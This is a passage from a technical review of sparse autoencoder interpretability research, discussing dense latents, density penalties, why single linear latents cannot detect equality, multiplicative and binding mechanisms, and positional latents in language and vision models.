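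*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, reports that most dense latents never fire together with their opposites. Two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens can therefore represent one variable that is active on 80%. A researcher who counted them separately would mistake that variable for two less dense ones.

The zero point of a pair of latents can also mislead, because it may be the variable's average rather than zero. According to the workshop version, dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias vector. If the bias supplies a variable's average value, the two latents measure departures from that average. Suppose $d$ is the first number minus the second, and the first is usually larger by 0.3. With a bias of 0.3, the latent that looks like "the first is larger" would not fire when $d=0.1$, and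 its opposite could, even though the first number is larger.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues investigated what dense latents represent by running automated tests on SAEs with about 16,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes but gave shares for only two classes, both at layer 25.

| Class | What it follows | Test | Share of dense latents at layer 25 | Relational? |
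|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size | Not given | Yes |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this text | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way | Not given | Probably |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in them | 40% | No |
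| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share it | 20% | No |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 | Not given | No |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 | Not given | No known comparison |

Context-binding latents are harder to classify than position latents, but their meaning seems to depend on the text they appear in.

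The nullspace class is named after the nullspace of the unembedding matrix, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores directly, yet the residual stream has a large component in them. They can still influence the output through normalisation, because the model divides the vector by a measure of its length before computing the scores. If a vector has a component of 3 in directions that affect the scores and 4 in directions that don't, its length is 5, and dividing by this length shrinks the first component to 0.6. Without the 4, the first component would be 1 after normalisation, so the scores would be further apart and the model more confident.

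The interventions fit this account for at least one pair. Removing the pair's direction made the model's predictions more certain (lower in entropy), and the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect on entropy. The 40% is therefore the share of dense latents that point in particular directions, whether or not their function is known.

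Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, of which 21 are dense. The one for "R" fires on 16% of tokens, while one for words beginning with "Br" fires on 0.6%. As with latents for repetition, density depends on how finely the dictionary divides a variable. Neither the alphabet latents nor the meaningful-word latents compare one thing with another. The principal-component latents have no clear interpretation.

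Evidence that dense latents are real therefore does not yet show that SAEs find relational features. The retraining experiment, for example, used layer 25, where up to 60% of dense latents are nullspace or alphabet latents. Latents for position within a sentence or paragraph are common only before layer 10, and context-binding latents occur mostly in the middle layers, though some latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Repeating the experiment at layer 5 or 12 would give more evidence about relational features.

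Sun and colleagues also explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. The rest could include comparisons that nobody thought to test for, but Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A latent that responded to any of 200 unrelated features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, would fire on about 18% of tokens without representing any dense variable. Most of their interpretation is based on a single model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer.

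### Whether to suppress dense latents

The first argument for removing dense latents was that they were hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more of them than Gated SAEs, and that they tend to be less interpretable than other latents. An informal experiment, *Remove high-frequency features from 0_8192 layer 3*, suggested that frequent latents might also matter little to the model. It deleted 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, which brought L0 just below 40, and compared the result with another dictionary with the same L0. The pruned dictionary had a larger squared error but preserved slightly more of the language model's performance. But the cut-off was well below 10%, so many of the deleted latents may not have been dense in the sense used here.

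Smith and colleagues changed the training penalty instead. They kept the L0 term and added one that grows with the square of each latent's density, so that the penalty has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0=0.1$, the penalty is 1.1 times the usual amount for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and six times the usual amount for one that fires on 50%. They considered squaring the densities without keeping the L0 term, but this would penalise rare latents too little and make the densities cluster around their mean.

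They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the density distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from example texts, then use it to estimate the latent's activation on new texts. The score was the rank correlation between estimated and true activations. An unweighted average over latents showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new penalty tended to score better than the standard one, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The weighting makes sense because without it, a few unreadable latents could account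 for most of the reconstruction and hardly affect the average. But it also means that removing hard-to-explain dense latents can raise the score whether or not they represent something real.

Smith and colleagues were unsure that the change was an improvement. They had not tested the SAEs on uses such as steering, and they thought dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted. The penalty might also split one dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to read, because splitting reduces the penalty. With $p_0=0.1$, a latent active on 50% of tokens adds $3.0\lambda$ to the loss, while 50 latents that divide those tokens evenly add only $0.55\lambda$ in total. Under the ordinary L0 penalty, both would add the same amount.

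One reader raised a similar objection in the published discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post about the penalty. Dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. They would then fire often and look uninterpretable individually, and splitting them up would take the SAE further from the model's own features even as interpretability scores improved. The reader also saw no principled reason to penalise the spread of densities, whereas the usual sparsity penalty at least relates to how concisely the activations can be described.

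The DeepMind researchers agreed that something like this was plausible. They considered ad hoc training methods acceptable as long as the evaluation measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do. Evaluation seems the more serious problem for relational features. An SAE could replace a latent for "larger" with separate latents for larger prices, larger ages and larger distances. Each would be easier to explain than the original, but none would show that the model makes the same comparison in all three cases.

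Sun and colleagues later cited the penalty as an example of what their results challenge, although Rajamanoharan worked on both projects. Google DeepMind has nevertheless continued to use a version of it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of SAEs for Gemma 3 trained with a main penalty that keeps L0 near a target and a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the secondary penalty prevented such latents from forming. The absence of a dense latent from these SAEs is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 3 does not represent a dense variable. Ma and colleagues probably used the same suite to look for reasoning features in Gemma 3. If so, they were unlikely to find a dense latent for reasoning.

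### Dense features without pairs

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson studied dense units in a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Of this transcoder's 30 million units, they examined the ten densest and found plausible interpretations for six.

Many of these concerned tokenisation or grammar. Some fired on content words, newlines or commas, which are not relational. Others marked places where a sentence was unlikely to end, or where a sentence or clause could end, and these depend on how a token relates to the words before it. Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense units because they had expected such a large dictionary to split them into sparser ones. But ten units are a small sample, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary.

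They found no antipodal pairs. The two units closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could, had a cosine similarity of only $-0.14$. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs in a transcoder, because its units represent transformations, not positions along a line. This supports the idea that dense variables are not unique to SAEs, though the pairs may be a product of how SAEs represent them.

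### Reading a single dense latent

The workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. The dense latents spanned much the same subspace each time, but the individual latents differed. The shared subspace is the more notable result, because identically trained SAEs learn different features in general, according to evidence from Paulo and Belrose cited in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026).

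Zhao's argument about rotating latents that are always active together can explain this. If a model stores two dense variables, $p$ and $q$, along perpendicular directions, an SAE could instead learn latents for

$$\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}.$$

If $p$ and $q$ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, every rotation has the same penalty, so which one the SAE learns can depend on the random seed.

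The penalty can even favour the wrong rotation. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, their average absolute values sum to 1, while those of the two mixtures sum to about 0.94. With a small L1 penalty, the SAE would get a lower loss by learning the mixtures. An L0 penalty also favours the mixtures, because they are close to zero more often. Agreement between seeds would therefore not prove that a dense latent matches one of the model's variables.

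Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's dense variables without aligning with them. They suspect this of their latents for sentence and paragraph position, which are hard to tell apart. The name "sentence-position latent" may therefore describe only part of what the latent represents, and ablating the latent could disturb two variables.

Researchers could more safely study the subspace as a whole by training a linear probe on all the dense latents together and comparing it with the best single latent. If the joint probe predicted "larger" well on new text and no single latent did, the SAE would have kept the relation but spread it over several latents. A test that examines one latent at a time, such as Gao and colleagues' 61 tasks, would wrongly count the relation as missing.

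## The view that the cause is the linear form of the dictionary, not its sparsity

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that the model stores each comparison along a separate direction. It may instead store only the two things being compared. An SAE latent responds to a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates, and for some comparisons no weighted sum gives the answer. In those cases, weakening the sparsity penalty would make no difference.

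### Why one latent cannot detect equality

Suppose the activation vector at one token contains two variables, $s$ and $t$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. They might record whether two nouns are plural ($+1$) or singular ($-1$). If the model stores them along separate directions $u$ and $v$, the vector is

$$h=s\,u+t\,v.$$

A ReLU latent fires when $\alpha s+\beta t+\gamma>0$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on its encoder direction and $\gamma$ is its bias. To detect whether the two nouns agree in number, it would have to fire on both equal pairs and stay silent on both unequal ones:

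$$\begin{aligned}
(+1,+1):&\quad \alpha+\beta+\gamma>0\\
(-1,-1):&\quad -\alpha-\beta+\gamma>0\\
(+1,-1):&\quad \alpha-\beta+\gamma\le 0\\
(-1,+1):&\quad -\alpha+\beta+\gamma\le 0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top two lines gives $2\gamma>0$, and adding the bottom two gives $2\gamma\le 0$. These contradict each other, so no such latent exists. The argument doesn't use the penalty weight $\lambda$, so it holds even for an SAE with no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta$ fails in the same way, because it would need both $\gamma>\theta$ and $\gamma\le\theta$.

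Minsky and Papert published the classic form of this result in 1969 for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true and is therefore the opposite of equality. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a similar proof and stresses that the limit applies to single-layer classifiers, not to networks with more layers. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the general condition. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else.

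TopK latents are more flexible, because whether one fires depends on the others. With $k=1$, suppose one latent always has the value 1 before selection and two others have the values $s-t$ and $t-s$. If $s$ and $t$ differ, one of the others reaches 2 and is selected. If they are equal, both of the others are 0 and the constant latent is selected, so it fires exactly on equal pairs. But training would not reward this, because the equal pairs produce the vectors $u+v$ and $-u-v$, and adding the same vector to both reconstructions cannot bring them closer to the originals on average.

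The limit doesn't apply to every comparison. If the model stores two numbers, $x$ and $y$, along $u$ and $v$, their difference is a weighted sum, and a latent can fire exactly when $x>y$. It still can't fire exactly when $x=y$, because it would have to fire only when the difference falls in a narrow band around zero. A single latent may therefore be able to represent "larger" at a layer where no single latent can represent "the same".

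### What an SAE could learn instead

Two latents together can do what a single latent cannot. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the decoder bias is zero. One dictionary that reconstructs $h$ perfectly has an antipodal pair of latents for $s$ and another pair for $t$, so two latents are always active. Another such dictionary has one latent for each of the four combinations of $s$ and $t$, such as "both plural" along $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, so only one latent is active at a time. The second dictionary has a lower penalty under both L0 and L1.

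In that dictionary, the nouns agree whenever "both plural" or "both singular" is active. A linear probe could therefore detect agreement from the latents, even though it could not from the activation vector. In this case, the sparsity penalty makes the relation easier to find.

This solution needs more latents as the number of possible values grows. Two variables with 100 values each have 10,000 combinations, of which 100 are equal pairs, and the dictionary might have no latents for the rarer ones.

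### After the model has made the comparison

The model can compute equality with two ReLU neurons in an MLP block:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)=|s+t|.$$

The result is 2 when $s$ and $t$ are equal and 0 when they are not. Subtracting 1 gives $e$, which is $+1$ for equal pairs and $-1$ for unequal ones. If the block adds this to the residual stream along a new perpendicular direction $g$, the vector becomes

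$$h'=s\,u+t\,v+e\,g.$$

A latent with encoder direction $g$ now fires exactly on equal pairs. The argument from linearity therefore applies only before this block, so whether it explains a missing relation depends on which layer the SAE was trained on.

The SAE might still not learn this latent. The table compares the two kinds of dictionary, again assuming perpendicular directions of length 1 and no decoder bias.

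| | Before the model computes equality | After |
|---|---|---|
| Can one ReLU latent detect equality? | No | Yes |
| Active latents, with an antipodal pair per variable | 2 | 3 |
| Active latents, with one latent per combination | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values, with an antipodal pair per variable | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of latent values, with one latent per combination | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Latents for combinations have the lower penalty in both columns, so an SAE could lack an "equal" latent at either layer. At the earlier layer no such latent is possible, while at the later one it is possible but adds to the penalty. Linearity and sparsity are not fully separate explanations.

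Image models provide evidence of how much the layer can matter. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studies vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the harder task, each image shows two pairs of objects, and the model has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. To do this, it first needs to judge whether the objects within each pair match.

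In a model pretrained to match images with captions, attention in the early layers stayed mostly within each object. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5. Linear probes for whether a pair matched were also most accurate at about that layer. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as different. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

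In deeper layers the probe still worked, but the intervention no longer did. An SAE trained on too early a layer might therefore have no direction for "same" to learn, while one trained on too late a layer might learn a direction that no longer affects the answer. But Lepori and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on these tasks, and several models with other kinds of pretraining did not show the same pattern, so the results don't establish that a language model stores "same" in this way when it processes ordinary text.

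Language models may make many such comparisons readable even when no task requires them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in models. Marks was concerned that a probe trained to detect one feature, using only examples where a second feature is absent, could learn the XOR instead and give the wrong answer whenever the second feature is present.

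The model may not use these XOR directions, since even randomly initialised networks make many functions of their inputs linearly readable, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Some XOR signals may also be weak. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading out an XOR takes weights as large as 13.3, compared with at most 4 for a single input. A direction that needs such large weights probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so an SAE would gain little from representing it.

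To test whether a comparison is still uncomputed at some layer, researchers could train both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the layer contains the information but not in a form that a single ReLU latent can detect. If the linear probe also succeeds, they should look at the SAE's training for an explanation.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The idea that learning relations requires multiplication is older than the use of SAEs in interpretability. *Learning to relate images* (Memisevic, 2012) reviews models that learn how one image differs from another, such as how far a scene has moved between two video frames. Standard sparse coding learns the content of single images, such as edges. The obvious way to extend it is to join two images into one vector, but each hidden unit then receives a sum of evidence from both. A bright pixel in the first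 image adds the same amount to this sum whatever the second image contains, so a unit intended to detect movement will also respond to the content of either image.

Multiplicative units instead respond to coincidences between the images. Take two rows of black (0) and white (1) pixels:

$$x=(1,0,0,1,0),\qquad y=(0,1,0,0,1).$$

The second row is the first shifted one place to the right. The product $x_i y_j$ is 1 only if pixel $i$ of $x$ and pixel $j$ of $y$ are both white. Adding up all the products $x_i y_{i+1}$ gives 2, while adding up the products $x_i y_i$, which would be evidence of no movement, gives 0. A general unit weights every possible product:

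$$z_k=\sum_{i,j}w_{ijk}\,x_i\,y_j.$$

If $s$ and $t$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, their product $st$ is $1$ when they are equal and $-1$ when they are not. Squaring their sum also tests for equality, because $(s+t)^2=2+2st$, which is 4 for equal pairs and 0 for unequal ones. Memisevic uses the same identity to explain energy models, an older family of motion detectors that square the outputs of image filters and add the results.

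Memisevic demonstrates the method with a model trained on pairs of random-dot images, where the second image is a shifted copy of the first. The dots have no structure within either image, so the only thing to learn is the shift. The model could infer the direction of motion from a new pair of images and apply it to a third image.

The main drawback is the number of weights, about 4.8 million for images of 169 pixels and 169 hidden units. Writing each weight as a sum of 256 terms, each the product of three factors, reduces this to about 130,000. In effect, the model filters each image separately, multiplies the filter outputs in pairs and adds up the results.

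Transformers also multiply activations together. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the inner product of two vectors, one computed from each token. A standard SAE's encoder has no comparable operation.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products to the decoder. Each latent still depends on a weighted sum, but the reconstruction includes terms for pairs and triples of latents. With $z$ for the latents, the version with pairs alone has the form

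$$\hat x=b+\sum_i z_i\,a_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}z_i z_j\,b_{ij}.$$

They argue that a linear decoder can't distinguish "Starbucks" from text that merely combines "star" and "coffee", unless the company has its own latent. Across four language models and three kinds of SAE, adding product terms to the decoder raised the F1 score of probes on the latents by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents fired together, which suggests the product terms do more than record which latents co-occur.

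But the equality proof still applies to ReLU latents with this decoder, because the encoder has not changed. Even when the model has computed equality, the SAE might not need an "equal" latent, because the new decoder could rebuild $e\,g$ from the products of the latents for $s$ and $t$. A researcher would then have to inspect the interaction terms to find the relation.

Interactions between latents also matter less for some purposes than this argument might suggest. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They tested 18 combinations of model and behaviour, including a greater-than task. Adding up the effects of single latents predicted the ranking of the subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including terms for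 pairs raised it to 0.996. The gain from pair terms was much larger, from 0.587 to 0.779, in an experiment that combined steering directions on difficult multiple-choice questions. These results concern latents that the SAE had already found. The removal experiment left the reconstruction error in place, so it provides no evidence about relations that the SAE had missed.

### Order and roles

Many relations, unlike equality, are not symmetric. Wattenberg and Viégas used the example of a duck and a capybara to point out that a plain sum cannot represent which animal is on top. They survey several ways a network could keep this information, which have different consequences for SAEs.

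The simplest is additive matrix binding. The network applies a different fixed matrix to each item before adding them:

$$r=Ax+By.$$

Suppose the matrix $A$ marks the animal on top and $B$ the one underneath, and let $d$ and $c$ be the vectors for the duck and the capybara. The representation $r$ is then $Ad+Bc$ when the duck is on the capybara, and $Ac+Bd$ when the capybara is on the duck. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations in a high-dimensional space, $Ad$ and $Bd$ are nearly perpendicular, so one can tell from the inner product of $r$ with $Ad$ whether the duck is on top. Attention layers do something similar when they pass information from other tokens through fixed matrices.

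An SAE should be able to find these directions, but Wattenberg and Viégas predict that it would find each feature more than once, and they call the duplicates echo features. If the activations have the form $x+Ay$ and there are $m$ underlying features, the dictionary would contain about $2m$ latents. The latents for "duck on top" and "capybara underneath" would still specify the relation, but a researcher could label both "duck on top" and "duck underneath" as "duck" and overlook the difference in role.

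Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that the induction latents found by Kissane and colleagues may be an example. The latent for "board" would then be an echo of an ordinary feature for that word, but would also indicate that "board" is likely to come next. Finding a single linear map that turns many ordinary features into their suspected echoes would be strong evidence for the idea. Toy transformers that store ordered pairs allow more direct tests.

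Echoes could also explain why a direction that predicts a behaviour may control it poorly. Suppose a layer adds $A t_{i-1}$, a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, to the current token's vector $t_i$. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones could learn the direction $Av_{\text{tox}}$, where $v_{\text{tox}}$ is the model's original direction for toxicity. If the next word depends mostly on $v_{\text{tox}}$, removing $Av_{\text{tox}}$ will have little effect on it.

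Other mechanisms could hide relations more thoroughly. If a network stores a compressed version of the product $xy^{\mathsf T}$, then 1,000 features can produce up to a million combinations, each with its own direction. Many would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a dictionary with latents for "inspiring" and "architecture" but none for "inspiring architecture". They call such hidden features dark matter. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in text about poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. This would fit a product of features, though it doesn't show that the model computes one.

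A relation may also exist only between the vectors of two tokens. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that language models give related tokens a shared identifier. For some fixed matrix $A_{\text{id}}$, two tokens belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1\approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2.$$

The identifiers could be arbitrary and change from one text to the next, and then no direction would have a stable meaning for an SAE or a probe to learn. This is the equality problem with the two values in different vectors. Adding products to the SAE would not help unless it also received both tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors instead.

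They describe these arguments as conjectural and based on idealised settings. Evidence that real networks use product binding is mixed, and a study of the image model CLIP found little sign of it. Additive binding has a closer parallel in transformers, but it is also the mechanism SAEs should handle best. The case against linear dictionaries is therefore strongest for relations between tokens.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

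Some interpretability researchers object more broadly to any method that breaks down one layer's activations without using the rest of the network. Such a method finds patterns in the activations, which may differ from the variables the model computes with.

For example, the two neurons that compute equality output $(2,0)$ when both nouns are plural, $(0,2)$ when both are singular, and $(0,0)$ when they differ. The next step uses only the sum of these outputs, which is the model's variable for "equal". But the sparsest code for the outputs has one latent for each neuron, and neither latent means "equal". The activations alone give no reason to prefer the sum, so a researcher would have to look at the neurons' output weights to see that it matters.

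A sparse code can also merge variables that the model keeps apart. If a model represents red and blue squares and circles, one latent for each kind of object gives a sparser code than separate latents for colour and shape, even if later layers read colour and shape independently. Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, though. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, separate latents need six active units, while latents for pairs need nine. In both cases, the sparser code may not be the one the model uses.

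Activations can also reflect patterns that the model does not use. The values of two input variables might always lie on a curve in the training data, even if the model does not use the relationship between them. An SAE could still learn latents for segments of that curve. Steering and ablation cannot easily distinguish a variable the model uses from a direction close to it.

Defenders of SAEs reply that the latents can be useful without matching the model's own variables. Someone who knows what "red square" and "red circle" do later in the network can work out what "red" does. Critics answer that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which contain all the information in the activations without any reconstruction error. Piecing the model's variables together from the latents' later effects is the job the SAE was meant to do. For comparisons, the critics seem to have the better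 argument, because recovering "equal" from latents for 100 equal pairs would require finding all of them and recognising what they have in common.

The disagreement is partly about how much of a model's knowledge is represented as directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that models represent some concepts linearly from the strong claim that they represent every concept that way. Some models contain counterexamples to the strong claim. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and that replacing the model's position in that subspace changed its answers on two tasks. The interpretation of this circle is disputed, because it could also come from several correlated one-dimensional features packed into fewer dimensions.

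More radically, the model may make some comparisons without representing them explicitly. When a chess program chooses one move over another after searching thousands of positions, the reasons are spread across the whole search, and no single variable contains them. A language model could likewise compare two things through many small mechanisms that together produce the right answer. The result would presumably be represented as a direction by the time the model chose its next word, but the steps that led to it might not be.

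## Position in the text

Position is the best-studied of the three test cases. SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is usually absent, but every token has a position, so this is a demanding test. SAEs still learn two kinds of latents for position. Some rise or fall steadily with distance from a boundary. Others each cover a limited range of positions, so a researcher has to combine a group of them to read the position.

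### Index and distance

A token's index is its place in the model's input, counted from the first token. Its distance from a boundary is the number of tokens since a point in the text such as the last full stop. Adding a sentence at the start of a text raises the index of every later token but doesn't change its distance from the start of its own sentence.

Of a token's index and its distance from the last full stop, only the distance is plainly relational. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each index, which it adds to the token's embedding before the first layer. The 17th token gets the same vector in every text, so its index is available from that token alone, much like the identity of the word. To find the distance from the last full stop, the model has to use attention to locate the full stop. Distance from the start of the text is a borderline case, because it is the same number as the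 index.

Many newer models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3, have no vector for the index. They use rotary embeddings, which act only inside attention. An attention head compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k$ from an earlier one, after rotating pairs of their coordinates by an angle proportional to each token's index. For one such pair, with the query at index $m$ and the key at index $n$,

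$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{\mathsf T}(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q^{\mathsf T}R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

where $R_\alpha$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the result depends only on the offset between the two tokens. The offset is a relation between two vectors and need not appear in either of them. An SAE on the residual stream can therefore find position in such a model only if attention has added it there.

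*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in image models that divide each picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. In four models with learned position vectors, about 20 of an SAE's 3,840 latents responded to particular rows or columns. In the main model, most of these latents covered a band one or two rows or columns wide, and together the bands tiled the grid in order. A linear probe on that model identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time. Zeroing the positional latents reduced its accuracy to 22.9%, while zeroing the same number of random latents left it at 99.1%. Moving the positional latents' values between patches of the same image, with the pixels unchanged, lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points.

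Mannes and colleagues found no comparable latents in four models with rotary embeddings. This is weaker evidence, because SAE reconstruction alone distorted the spatial structure in these models. Their probes are more informative. At an early layer, probes for row and column were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image, but only 14% to 56% accurate in the interior. These models seem to compute a patch's position from its relation to the border, so even a position that appears absolute can be derived from a relation.

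### Latents for the index in GPT-2

An early example, from 2024, is an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer. That input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so every combination of the two can be checked. The training texts were 128 tokens long. Only about 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents were positional, and most of those covered a range of positions.

The SAE has fewer positional latents than positions because the vectors for neighbouring indices are very similar. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, a single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct each with an error of only 1% of its squared length. Two separate latents would remove this error, but they would have such similar encoder directions that both would tend to fire at both positions, which would increase the sparsity penalty.

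The SAE fails on texts longer than 128 tokens. Its reconstruction error becomes larger than that of a random vector of similar magnitude. Latents for early ranges of positions fire again much later in the text, and latents for particular tokens fire when those tokens are absent. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fires late in the text on the word fragment "leep". The SAE has no latents for the later position vectors, which overlap with the directions it has learned. SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, do not seem to have this problem.

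Gao and colleagues found much broader positional latents deeper in GPT-2 Small, at layer 8. In each of the several SAEs they examined, all trained on texts of 64 tokens, the two densest latents represented the same two things. One fires increasingly strongly towards the end of the text and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more strongly towards the beginning, excluding the first token, and is active on about 35%. Both seem to stop abruptly at low values, which Gao and colleagues attribute to TopK. If the two never fire together, about a quarter of tokens activate neither, presumably those near the middle of the text. This would be the same kind of gap that the penalty produced around zero in the worked example of a difference $d$.

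The third densest latent marks the first token, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. But it is active on about 30% of tokens, and only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95% of its activations are on other tokens. These are much weaker, and Gao and colleagues suspect they are interference. Similarly, the latent for repetition responds most strongly to series of dates or chapter numbers, but a random sample of its activations usually looks unrelated to repetition. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would find a clear explanation for each latent, but it would be wrong for most of the tokens on which the latent fires.

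### Distance from the start of a sentence

The position latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B are better evidence about relational features, because they track boundaries within the text. For each dense latent, the team measured the residual stream's projection onto the latent's decoder direction over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They calculated this projection's rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text.

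The cut-off for a position latent, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, is moderate and accounts for about 16% of the variance in the ranks. But the latents that passed form clear groups of outliers, and full stops and line breaks are only rough markers of where sentences and paragraphs begin. Sun and colleagues tested a paragraph latent at layer 5, one of the early layers where such latents are common, by adding line breaks that were only formatting. Its direction still followed the real paragraphs, so the latent seems to track the structure of the text more closely than the variable used to find it does.

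The test measured projections, not the latents' activations after the JumpReLU threshold. Sun and colleagues chose this because they expected the direction to encode position whether or not a token reached the threshold. Projections are a reasonable way to find out what the model represents, but they are weaker evidence of what the SAE's output preserves. If a latent fires on 15% of tokens, 85% of the measurements come from tokens where it is inactive. Its activations could then show that a sentence has just begun but give no information about the rest of the sentence, even though projections onto its direction order the whole sentence correctly.

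The test would also miss latents that respond to intermediate distances. A latent that fired only in the middle third of every text would depend strongly on position, but its rank correlation with distance from the start would be close to zero. The study included only dense latents, so it would also miss any that fired over only a narrow range of distances.

### How latents tile a curve

A sparse autoencoder can have latents for intermediate values only if the model stores the variable along a curve. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so if the values lie on a straight line, it always fires at one end of the range. On a circle, the boundary cuts off an arc, so a latent can fire for any limited range of values and not outside it.

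Suppose the model stores a variable as an angle $\varphi$ on a circle of radius 1, using perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$h(\varphi)=\cos\varphi\;u+\sin\varphi\;v.$$

Let an SAE have $n$ decoder directions evenly spaced around the circle, separated by an angle $\Delta=2\pi/n$. A point at an angle $t$ past one direction is exactly the sum of that direction and the next, with weights

$$\frac{\sin(\Delta-t)}{\sin\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sin t}{\sin\Delta}.$$

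As $\varphi$ increases, the weight on one latent falls while the weight on the next rises. Their sum averages $(2/\Delta)\tan(\Delta/2)$, and the L1 penalty is proportional to this sum.

| Latents around the circle | Density of each latent | Average sum of latent values | Share of energy lost if only one latent can be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.03 | 3% |
| 50 | 4% | 1.00 | 0.1% |

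The four latents in the first row are two antipodal pairs, one for each axis. Without a penalty, 50 latents are no better than four, because both reconstruct the circle perfectly. An L1 penalty or a limit of one active latent favours more latents, while an L0 penalty that allows two active latents favours neither. These figures assume the best possible weights, which a one-layer encoder can only approximate.

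On a straight line, the extra latents would have no such advantage, because all the positive values share one direction. Curvature therefore makes tiling worthwhile, and the sparsity constraint affects how fine the tiles are.

Tiling also allows sparse latents to encode a variable that is present on every input. The angle always has a value, but with 50 latents, each one is active on only 4% of inputs, so none would count as dense.

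### Counting characters in a line

The clearest example in a language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025). They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is tokens of varying length. To find variables that followed this count, they rewrapped prose to 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers, with 10 million latents.

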